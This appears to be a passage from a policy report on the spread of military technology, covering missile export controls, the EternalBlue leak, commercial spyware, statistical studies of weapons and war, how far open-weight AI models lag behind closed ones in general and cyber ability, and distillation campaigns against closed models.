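Supporters credit the regime with slowing or stopping several other missile programmes. The best example is the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 900 km that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq were developing with parts and expertise from Western European companies. The new rules covered those suppliers, and the project collapsed around 1989. Egypt then went back to North Korea for Scud technology, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *North Korea's Scud Story*. The controls probably kept Egypt from getting a better missile, but they did not end its missile programme.

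Pressure on an ally had a clearer effect. South Korea successfully tested a ballistic missile in 1978, and the United States persuaded it not to start production. In the 1980s South Korea developed another missile but, again under American pressure, cut its range from 250 km to 180 km and deployed only twelve launchers. In return it received more military aid, and the US Army brought short-range missiles back to the country. The United States could not make North Korea a comparable offer, and its sanctions on the North Korean exporter in 1996 and 1998 did not stop the trade.

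The United States has since applied the rules to drones less strictly. A large armed drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper exceeds both Category I thresholds, so the regime treats it much like a missile. For years, American officials turned down requests from friendly governments for such drones, and some of those governments bought Chinese drones instead. The Washington Institute names Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the buyers.

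- In July 2020 the United States began treating some large drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II, as Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) records.
- In January 2025 President Biden told officials to be more flexible about Category I exports to partners with strong export controls of their own, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*.
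- In September 2025 the State Department said it would review exports of advanced drones as if they were fighter jets. Reuters reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s.

The United States made the last change without waiting for the other members to agree (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Some analysts want the United States to go further. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that spreading American missiles and drones to selected partners is "part of the solution".

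Export restraint is hard to sustain once a rival is willing to sell, because the buyer gets the weapon anyway and the rival gets the money and the relationship with the buyer. A government that refuses to export AI-enabled weapons is likely to hear this argument from its own manufacturers.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, an exploit written by the US National Security Agency (NSA), is the clearest case of a superpower's software being turned against other countries. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The NSA, which spies on foreign communications, had found a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers. EternalBlue could take over a vulnerable computer across a network without the user clicking on anything. The agency reportedly used it for about five years.

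An anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue and other NSA tools and published them on 14 April 2017. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited before the tools were published. Even so, according to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017), attackers used one of the leaked tools to infect more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before the first famous attack.

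That attack, WannaCry, began on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, and EternalBlue let it spread from machine to machine without human help. It reached at least 150 countries, and the United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised the American government for stockpiling flaws that it could not keep secret.

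NotPetya followed on 27 June, less than eleven weeks after the leak. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and it used EternalBlue and a second stolen NSA exploit (The Hacker News, 2017). American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with creating it. The attack began in Ukraine but quickly spread to other countries, even hitting companies in Russia.

According to the indictment, just three American and European victims lost nearly $1 billion. One was a hospital network in Pennsylvania, which lost access for about a week to critical systems, including some used in cardiology and surgery (Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*). Estimates of the worldwide cost reach $10 billion (CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*). Estimates for WannaCry range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion.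 These totals are rough because most victims never published their losses.

Microsoft's patch made EternalBlue much less valuable. Computers with the March 2017 update were already safe from it when the Shadow Brokers published it, and the number of targets fell as more computers were updated. But many organisations were slow to update, and some ran old versions of Windows for which Microsoft issued emergency patches only after WannaCry. NotPetya could also steal passwords from an unpatched computer and use them to enter patched ones on the same network. Attackers used the second NSA exploit again in October 2017, seven months after the patch became available.

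The attackers gained little that lasted. WannaCry's creators collected well under a million dollars in ransom. NotPetya did great damage to Ukrainian businesses and government offices but did not change Ukraine's policy towards Russia. The United States lost a valuable spying tool but kept the people and methods that had produced it. The leak briefly spread destructive power very widely but left the ranking of states about the same.

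American tools have probably leaked again since. In 2025 Google tracked an iPhone hacking kit called Coruna, which contained 23 exploits, as it passed between users. A surveillance company's customer had it first, then a suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians, and then criminals in China used it for profit. Daring Fireball's *Google's Threat Intelligence Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit* (2026) quotes these findings. Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) reports that two former employees of L3Harris, an American defence contractor, said the company's hacking division built at least part of the kit.

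Peter Williams, a former executive of the same division, admitted stealing at least eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. The components were meant only for the American government and select allies (Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*). A court sentenced Williams to more than seven years in prison, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker. It seems plausible that Coruna leaked this way, but nobody has proved it. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had patched all 23 flaws by the time Google saw the kit in use, so the kit endangered phones running older software.

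A leaked AI model would be harder to deal with than a leaked exploit. An exploit stops working on every updated computer once engineers repair the flaw it uses, but a model that can search for new flaws would still be useful after they repaired the last one it found.

### Spyware as a service

Spyware gives its operator secret access to someone's phone, often including the messages, microphone and camera. The most advanced kind can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything. A government that wanted this capability once had to recruit and retain scores or hundreds of skilled hackers, as Third Way's *Unregulated Spyware's Threat to National Security* observes. Now it can pay a company that already employs such people. The best-known seller is NSO Group, an Israeli company whose product is Pegasus.

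The vendors also provide training, technical support and updates. Buyers need the updates because Apple and Google keep fixing the flaws that spyware relies on. A buyer that stops paying may soon have software that no longer infects current phones. Spyware is therefore more like rented access to a commercial AI model than like a stolen file.

Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, counted 74 governments that bought spyware or phone-forensics tools from companies between 2011 and 2023. They classified 44 of these governments as autocracies and found that 56 of the 74 had bought from firms based in or connected to Israel. The count can overstate the spread of spyware because it includes forensics devices, which work only on a phone the police have already seized, but it also leaves out any contract that stayed secret.

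A more recent British estimate is higher. In April 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre, part of British intelligence, said about 100 countries had bought commercial hacking software, up from 80 in 2023 (SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026)). Outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind this estimate, but it is probably the best available.

Many of these governments used spyware mainly against their critics. An earlier version of Feldstein's inventory, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2021), records that Saudi Arabia bought spyware from three vendors and targeted political opponents. Rwanda used Pegasus against dissidents. Democracies did similar things, including Spain, whose government targeted Catalan politicians.

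In 2021 a group of news organisations examined a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had apparently selected as possible targets. They identified more than 1,000 people, including 189 journalists and over 600 politicians and officials. Ten prime ministers, three presidents and a king were on the list, so some customers were evidently also interested in foreign governments. A number's presence on the list did not prove that anyone had hacked the phone.

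Western governments and companies have hurt individual spyware vendors. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, which brought the company close to bankruptcy. FinFisher, a German competitor, became insolvent and closed after police raids. WhatsApp sued NSO over attacks on its users, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million. A judge later cut this to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

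Feldstein and Kot describe governments switching from FinFisher and its Italian rival Hacking Team to NSO, and then to newer vendors such as Cytrox. Egyptian operators used NSO's Pegasus and Cytrox's Predator on the same opposition politician's phone at the same time. Sanctions have affected which companies sell spyware more than how many governments have it.

American policy has also been inconsistent. While Washington was sanctioning some spyware vendors, American investors were putting money into others, and in 2025 a group of them bought control of NSO. The United States is now the largest investor in the industry, according to WIRED's *The US is now the largest investor in commercial spyware*, which reported on *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025). Graham told WIRED that the policy response still does not address resellers and brokers, who help to hide which government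 is buying from whom.

Governments and hacking groups that cannot afford Pegasus can use cheaper spyware. One Pakistan-based group slightly modified a free spyware program from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used it against military officials and activists. Such code is cruder than Pegasus, but, as with open-weight AI models, no supplier can switch it off. Widely shared code also helps attackers stay anonymous.

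### Speed, durability and the case of North Korea

| | Scud missiles | EternalBlue | Commercial spyware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Egypt passed on Soviet missiles; North Korea copied them and sold the copies | An unknown party took it from the NSA; the Shadow Brokers published it | Companies sold it with training and updates |
| Time | 6–7 years to full production of a copy; almost 20 to the tests in Pakistan and Iran | 4 weeks to WannaCry; under 11 to NotPetya | Quick for each buyer; about 15 years to reach some 100 countries |
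| Who gained | North Korea, Iran, Pakistan and Syria | North Korea, Russia and criminals, briefly | Mostly governments watching their opponents |
| Effect of controls | Stopped some projects and restrained allies, but missed sellers outside the regime | Secrecy failed; patches protected those who installed them | Damaged some companies, but buyers found others |
| Balance of power | Changed within regions | Little lasting change | Changed more within countries than between them |

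The software spread far faster than the missiles, but its effects also faded sooner. North Korea could keep a missile in a tunnel for ten years and still threaten Seoul with it, while an exploit loses targets as people update their computers. In Bas and Coe's model, a preventive attack is more likely when the expected shift in power is durable, so a rival's new missile factory is more likely to provoke one than a new exploit.

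A stolen frontier model could spread as quickly as EternalBlue and would stay useful for longer, though it would fall behind if the leader kept improving its models.

Most states that received missiles or spyware became more dangerous to their neighbours or their own citizens, and none became a great power. North Korea comes closest to being an exception. It was poor enough to suffer a famine in the 1990s, yet by 1999 Bermudez credited it with about 700 missiles, the largest ballistic missile force in the developing world. In August 1998 it launched a three-stage rocket that apparently used a Nodong derivative as its first stage and a Scud derivative as its second. In 2017 it tested missiles able to reach the American mainland.

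North Korea can strike the United States with nuclear weapons, so it is more than a regional threat. But it still fails Monteiro's test for a great power, because it can't project conventional military power around the world and its economy is a tiny fraction of South Korea's. Its missiles have mainly made it very risky to invade, as have its nuclear warheads, its alliance with China and its artillery within range of Seoul. Iran, which has many missiles but no known bomb, has been at war with the United States and Israel since February 2026.

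North Korea may have affected other countries more by supplying missiles than by building its own arsenal. The Soviet Union, which developed the Scud, had refused to sell it to North Korea, partly for fear of raising tension in the region. Once North Korea could produce the missile itself, the Soviet Union could no longer control who else got it. At the end of 2023 Russia, short of missiles of its own, began firing North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine.

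## Statistical studies of weapons spread, polarity and war

Both sides of the debate about nuclear weapons can cite the Kargil war as evidence, and the same is true of most single cases. Political scientists have therefore compared many countries over many years to see which states acquire a new weapon and whether they then fight more or less. AI-enabled weapons are too new and too hard to count for such a study, so the nearest substitutes are records of drones, nuclear weapons and arms imports.

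### Which states acquire drones

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, assembled the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek them. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than regimes that mix features of the two. A country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would obtain the most sophisticated models, as the theory of adoption capacity implies. The study's main weakness is its small number of cases, since only three countries (the United States, Britain and Israel) had armed drones before 2011.

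Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and again found that states facing security threats were more likely to pursue them. States seeking status were also more likely to do so. Regime type had no significant effect up to 2010, but from 2011, once China had begun to export armed drones, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain them.

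In an earlier article, *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), the same three researchers counted 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven bought from China, and nine of those were non-democracies, according to the full text in Majalla. The United States, restricted by missile export rules, supplied only France. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in those years.

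The explanation is persuasive because the buyers and the seller match. Still, it depends on 18 acquisitions. There were also wars in Syria, Libya and Yemen in the years after 2011, and the Islamic State rose, which might have made non-democracies in the region want armed drones more, whoever was selling them.

Later purchases suggest that the regime pattern depended on who was selling. In *Civilian casualties continue to rise as armed MALE drones spread*, the campaign group Drone Wars UK counts 54 operators of medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which are large and reusable, up from 20 at the start of 2021. Türkiye supplied 21 of the 28 operators that joined in the past five years, and its customers include Poland as well as Burkina Faso, Mali and Togo. The newest operators include Belgium, Croatia and Germany. A buyer's technological capacity also seems to matter less when a manufacturer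 will sell and maintain the complete system.

The number of operators more than doubled between the start of 2021 and the end of 2023, then rose by only about a quarter in the next three years. Drone Wars UK suggests that growth may have slowed because the Turkish manufacturer, Baykar, is short of capacity, because most willing buyers have already bought, or because some governments are waiting to see whether cheap one-way attack drones are a better purchase. The count leaves out those cheaper drones, which are closer to the autonomous weapons that worry most analysts.

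Counts of this kind are also uncertain. The 2020 article implies that 21 countries owned armed drones by 2019, but two of its three authors later put the number at 18. Researchers have to decide whether a country counts as an owner when it signs the contract, receives the aircraft or first flies it with a missile attached. Because there are so few owners, a handful of these decisions can change a study's result.

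### Why owners look more dangerous than they are

Every study of whether weapons cause war faces a selection problem. If threatened states are the ones that seek weapons, comparing owners with non-owners will mislead, because the owners already faced a greater risk of war.

In a hypothetical world of 100 states, 20 have hostile neighbors and each face a 10% chance of war in any year, while the other 80 each face a 1% chance. Ten of the threatened states and four of the safe ones buy a new weapon that has no effect on the risk of war.

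| | Threatened states | Safe states | Expected wars a year | Rate per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 10 | 4 | 1.04 | 7.4% |
| Non-owners | 10 | 76 | 1.76 | 2.0% |

Owners fight more than three times as often as other states, even though the weapon has no effect on their risk of fighting. If the weapon instead halved that risk, owners would still fight at a rate of 3.7%, nearly double that of other states, and an analyst who compared only the two rates would wrongly conclude that the weapon was destabilising.

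Researchers have several partial remedies. They can add control variables for measurable dangers, such as rivalries and border disputes. They can also use fixed effects, which compare each country with itself at other times and so remove the influence of anything permanent about it, such as a bad location. Fixed effects do not help if the danger rose just before the purchase and caused it. For that, researchers need an instrumental variable, something that changes how many weapons a country gets but has no other connection to its risk of war, and good ones are rare.

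Selection can also make a weapon look more effective than it is. When a government buys drones in the worst year of an insurgency, violence will probably fall afterwards even if the drones have no effect, because exceptionally bad years are usually followed by more ordinary ones.

### Nuclear weapons and the frequency of conflict

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, sorted conflicts from the first three decades after 1945 by whether neither side, one side or both had nuclear weapons. They found that no two nuclear-armed states had gone to war with each other, and concluded that letting some more countries acquire the bomb might reduce the risk of war, particularly where a nuclear state faced a non-nuclear rival.

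Their comparison did little to account for selection and included very few nuclear pairs. It also depended on how war is defined. Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other on their border in 1969, but too few died to meet the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths that researchers usually use to define a war.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, used far more data, covering pairs of states from 1885 to 2000, and added statistical controls. The odds of war fell steeply when both states had nuclear weapons and rose when only one did. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, pointed out that the estimate for two nuclear states, taken literally, implied that such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs.

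Such an estimate is not credible. When a group contains no wars, a standard model fits the data better and better as the estimated risk approaches zero, so the estimation never converges, though the software may still report a number. Bell and Miller used methods they considered more suitable and found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war, nor significantly more or less prone to smaller clashes. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war, apparently because countries take on wider interests after they get nuclear weapons.

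Finding that war between nuclear states is "not significantly less likely" is weaker than finding that it is "equally likely". Nine nuclear states form only 36 pairs. If, for illustration, two ordinary states went to war on average once in 5,000 years, 36 such pairs would average one war about every 140 years, so decades without one would be unremarkable even if nuclear weapons had no effect. Some nuclear pairs are bitter enemies, and we would expect them to fight more often than ordinary states, so the actual record is more informative than this example, but not enough to settle the question. Waltz may be right about nuclear deterrence even though the statistics cannot confirm it.

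Other researchers have asked when conflict happens, which may be a more useful question for a technology that is still spreading. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, compared new nuclear states with experienced ones. He used a standard list of militarised disputes, which includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting, and looked at whether the target of a challenge responded with military action of its own. New nuclear states were more likely to respond this way, and their own challenges were more likely to draw such a response. Both were less likely for experienced nuclear states. Horowitz infers that governments gradually learn what nuclear weapons can and cannot do for them, and that their opponents learn too.

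The effect of a nuclear arsenal's age is hard to separate from other changes over time. The observations of "new" and "experienced" nuclear states come from the same few countries, and the superpowers' early nuclear years were also the early years of the Cold War. Relations might have become calmer for political reasons rather than because the arsenals were older.

Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012), in *Conventional Wisdom?*, examined how often other states targeted a country at each stage of nuclear development, from exploring the idea to actively pursuing a weapon to having one, between 1945 and 2001. The risk of attack was higher for states that were trying to get nuclear weapons and lower once they had succeeded. The theory of preventive war predicts this pattern, and Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria are familiar examples of such attacks.

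Selection is a problem here too. Fewer than twenty states ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, and many did so because they already had dangerous enemies, who might have attacked anyway. Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, tried to account for the reasons states seek the bomb. They found that possession had little effect on how often states got into disputes but seemed to bring them diplomatic influence. This result does not directly contradict Sobek and colleagues, because a higher risk before acquisition and a lower one afterwards could roughly cancel out over a country's whole history.

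### Drones, arms imports and violence inside states

Enough countries have acquired armed drones to allow some statistical studies, though most concern terrorism. In *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied 18 countries that had armed drones, from 2001 to 2019. Their methods included fixed effects for country and year, which compare each country after it acquired drones with its own past while accounting for worldwide trends.

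Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?*, estimated that countries with armed drones had about six fewer terrorist attacks and 31 fewer deaths each year, falls of 35% and 75%. They were more confident about the direction than the size, because the figures varied with the choice of model. The chief weakness is that governments may have bought drones when terrorism was at its peak, in which case some of the decline would have happened without them. Countries also acquired drones in different years, so the usual fixed-effects method partly compares new owners with countries that already had drones. This can distort the estimate if the effect of a drone programme grows or fades with time.

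A drone programme might reduce terrorist bombings in a capital while prolonging a war in the provinces. In *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) argue that drones make civil wars more likely, longer and deadlier. Cheap commercial models give rebels some air power, so a rebellion that once looked hopeless may seem worth trying. Foreign governments can intervene without risking pilots. Constant surveillance makes it harder for either side to advance, which favours a stalemate.

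These mechanisms are plausible, and the researchers who proposed them give examples but no statistical tests. They also acknowledge that drones can have the opposite effect, because a government can use them to detect a rebellion early, and an army may win quickly against an enemy with few drones and poor air defences.

Raw measures of drone use have risen. Sixteen states used drones in 2018 and 40 did in 2023, according to both Schwartz and colleagues and Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*. Both also report that six non-state groups carried out drone attacks in the first of those years and 91 in the last. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* reports that drone strikes in Africa killed 69 people in 2020 and 1,176 in 2024.

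Over the same period, the number of strikes in Africa rose from 31 to 484. Deaths per strike barely changed, from about 2.2 to 2.4, so nearly all of the increase in deaths came from more frequent strikes. Nobody can tell from these totals how many of the victims would otherwise have died from artillery or bombs dropped by crewed aircraft.

Better statistical evidence exists for arms imports in general. Balestra and Caruso (2026), in *Arms Import and Civil Conflict Onset*, tested whether deliveries of major weapons predicted new civil conflicts in 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2022. They defined a new conflict as fighting that kills at least 25 people in a year after at least three years of peace. Excluding years in which a conflict was already under way left 2,429 country-years and about 78 new conflicts.

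A new conflict was more likely in a year when a country received arms deliveries that were unusually large for that country. The average risk of a new conflict was 3.2% a year. In the main estimate, a tenfold increase in deliveries is associated with a rise of about three percentage points, which nearly doubles the risk. The effect appears mostly in the year of delivery. Future deliveries did not predict present conflict, although one might expect them to if governments were arming for wars they saw coming.

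Balestra and Caruso caution that annual data are a crude way to detect preparations made over a few months, and that unrest too small to enter the conflict data could have prompted the purchases. They looked for an instrumental variable and rejected the candidates as too weak. Deliveries also explain only a very small part of the variation in when conflicts begin.

*The build-up of coercive capacities*, by Pamp, Rudolph and colleagues, used an instrument to estimate how arms imports affect the risk of civil war. As Balestra and Caruso describe it, the study covered 137 countries from 1949 to 2013, and the instrument was imports of weapons that are useless against rebels, such as anti-submarine systems. Governments don't buy these weapons because they expect an uprising, so the purchases can help separate a country's general demand for arms from its fear of civil war. Arms imports had no real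 effect in countries with little risk of conflict, but they raised the chance of a new conflict by up to 20 percentage points in countries with weak institutions or deep divisions. The instrument fails if naval purchases affect the risk of rebellion in some other way, for instance by using up money that would have paid for schools or police.

The kind of weapon may matter as well. *Arming for conflict, arming for peace?*, a study of small arms imports by 146 countries from 1993 to 2014, found either no effect on the outbreak of civil conflict or a lower risk of it. Rifles equip the police and soldiers who control territory from day to day, which may prevent some rebellions. AI-enabled weapons could lower or raise the risk. A surveillance system might help a weak government keep order, while a sudden shipment of attack drones might persuade its opponents to act before the government learns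 to use them. None of these studies isolates the effect of drones, let alone AI-enabled ones.

### Drones and war between states

There is no estimate of comparable quality for interstate war, mostly because such wars are rare. If the 54 operators have had armed drones for an average of five years each, and a state like them begins an interstate war about once in a hundred years, they would be expected to begin 2.7 wars if drones had no effect. If drones doubled the risk, the expected number would be 5.4. But even with no effect, five or more wars would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so a real doubling could easily go undetected.

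Studies of smaller disputes would have more events to count, but a rise in clashes would be hard to interpret because states may send drones into situations where they would never have risked a pilot.

Claims that the spread of drones has made interstate war more common or less common rest on theory and individual wars, so the question remains open.

### Whether multipolar systems have more or worse wars

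Polarity is a property of the whole international system, so researchers have to compare periods of history rather than countries in the same year.

*Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (Singer, Bremer and Stuckey, 1972), the best-known early study, compared how far population, industry and military strength were concentrated in a few great powers with the amount of great-power war between 1820 and 1965. More concentration went with less war in the twentieth century, as people who think a dominant power keeps the peace would expect, but with more war in the nineteenth. The study has only 29 observations, one for each five-year period, and splitting them by century leaves about 15 in each half.

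Mansfield's *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (1992) may help reconcile such results. It found that wars among major powers were most common at middling levels of concentration and less common at either extreme. If so, a study that fits a straight line could find an upward slope in one century and a downward slope in another. However, a curve can also fit a small amount of data by chance more easily than a straight line can.

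Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, went further back to find another bipolar period. He compared Europe from 1495 to 1521, which he classed as multipolar, with Europe from 1521 to 1559, when the Habsburgs and the Ottomans were far more powerful than the other states. The amount of war differed little between the two periods, and Hopf thought the balance between attack and defence explained it better than polarity did. His test avoids the complication of nuclear weapons, but it is a single comparison from an era of dynasties and mercenaries.

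Researchers usually classify the international system as multipolar from 1816 to 1945, bipolar until about 1990 and unipolar for some time afterwards. A dataset with a row for every year since 1816 therefore has more than 200 rows but only two changes of polarity. With one period of each type, any other difference between the periods could explain the differences in war that a study attributes to polarity. Nuclear weapons arrived in the same year as bipolarity, and decolonisation, the growth of trade and the memory of two world wars came at the same time or soon after.

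Luck is also hard to rule out. By the most widely used coding, great powers fought each other in about nine wars between 1816 and 1945. That rate would produce about three in the 44 years to 1989. The chance of none is about 5%, which looks like fairly good evidence that something had changed. But American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950. If China was already a great power, the count is one, and the chance of seeing no more than one is about 19%. The statistical result therefore depends on which states count as poles, the same question that has divided Shifrinson from Brooks and Wohlforth.

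The effect of polarity on the severity of wars is even harder to estimate. The two world wars account for most of the battle deaths in wars between states since 1816, and both began when there were several great powers. They provide most of the evidence suggesting that multipolarity produces the worst wars, but they are not independent cases, because the first helped to cause the second. These studies give no good reason to be confident that a multipolar world of AI-armed states would be more or less peaceful than one dominated by the United States and China.

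### Acquiring a weapon and having one

The most useful idea in this research for thinking about AI is that the years before a state acquires a powerful weapon, and perhaps the first years afterwards, may be more dangerous than the later years of possession.

The evidence for danger before acquisition is moderate. The results of Sobek and colleagues are consistent with Fearon's theory and with several attacks on nuclear programmes, but they come from a small number of threatened states. The evidence for danger just after acquisition is weaker and comes mainly from Horowitz's comparison of new and experienced nuclear states. Balestra and Caruso find that the risk of civil conflict rises in the year weapons are delivered. This is compatible with Horowitz's result, but it concerns non-nuclear weapons and conflict within states rather than between them.

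Applying this to AI requires a date of acquisition, and there may not be one. Rivals can detect a nuclear test, but they may not notice a software update to a drone, and then they have no reason to attack because of it. On the other hand, if a military replaces its software every few months, both it and its opponents may never become experienced in Horowitz's sense.

Dozens of states have bought armed drones, and it is hard to name one that a rival invaded to prevent the purchase. The nuclear pattern is more likely to apply to the training of a frontier model with decisive military uses, but no dataset contains such a case.

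## How fast AI capability leaks, and what controls have changed

Countries seldom acquire military AI on a clear date, so the closest available marker of its spread is the release date of an AI model. Researchers can test each new model against older ones, and they mostly compare open-weight models, which any government can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The results roughly measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, but they are a poor guide to the spread of drones and targeting systems, which depend on much more than a model.

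### How far behind open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. An open-weight model's lag is the number of days since the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

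How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind Anthropic when Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November, and the lag will grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Willison (2026) recorded in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, which puts Moonshot itself about 52 days behind Anthropic. Several earlier open-weight flagships came out between two and six months behind, including DeepSeek's R1 at 130 days.

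Other measurements of general ability give similar results. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026 (*Open-weight models*).

The lag is longer in hacking, which is probably the frontier-model skill with the most direct military use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on attacks against simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it matched closed models from four months earlier, and it got as far in the long attack as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI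 had measured gaps of six to ten months in 2025.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 was as good at hacking as a closed model released four months earlier. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and estimated that it was six to seven months behind closed models in hacking.

AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their results do not show that the gap widened between June and October, though it may have. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match them.

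### Why the real lag may be longer or shorter

These figures probably understate the American lead. They measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale, although its developer could use it earlier, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company finishes a model three months before releasing it and a Chinese company finishes its own one month before release, a published lag of three months means an actual lag of five. Comparisons limited to public models also leave out those that companies keep from the general public, such as Anthropic's Mythos models.

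Developers can also train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* checked for this across 17 tests and estimates that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Results on secret questions are the better guide to how a model would handle an unfamiliar military problem.

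Other errors make followers look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A government can also retrain an open model on its own secret technical material, which it usually cannot do with a closed model from a rival country.

An older model may also be good enough for a state that wants to read its neighbour's email. Epoch AI researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

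A lead of a given number of months is a bigger advantage when AI is improving quickly, so none of these figures shows how large the leader's advantage is. Epoch AI compares the average gap in 2026 to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That difference is noticeable, but it is hard to imagine that it alone would let one country dominate another.

### Distillation

Followers stay this close partly through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of better ones. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew, and they consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

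Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, gives volumes for distillation campaigns against its Claude models and attributes the campaigns to seven Chinese companies. Five are also on the government's list, and the other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime. An exchange in the table is one request and Claude's response.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic observed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
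|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The companies wanted Claude's reasoning as well as its answers, because a student model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its model-training systems, and Z.ai used it to grade training material.

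The exchange volumes show how hard the companies tried, but not how much they gained. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation can produce large improvements with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Anthropic competes with all of them, and outsiders cannot check its attributions.

The government's advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train its R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have made a mistake.

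China rejects the accusation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July 2026. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitments. China's commerce ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Moonshot denied that it had used distillation to build Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

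People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The second view seems more likely. Many companies could collect Claude's answers, but few have built a model close to the frontier, so those that succeeded must have had other strengths.

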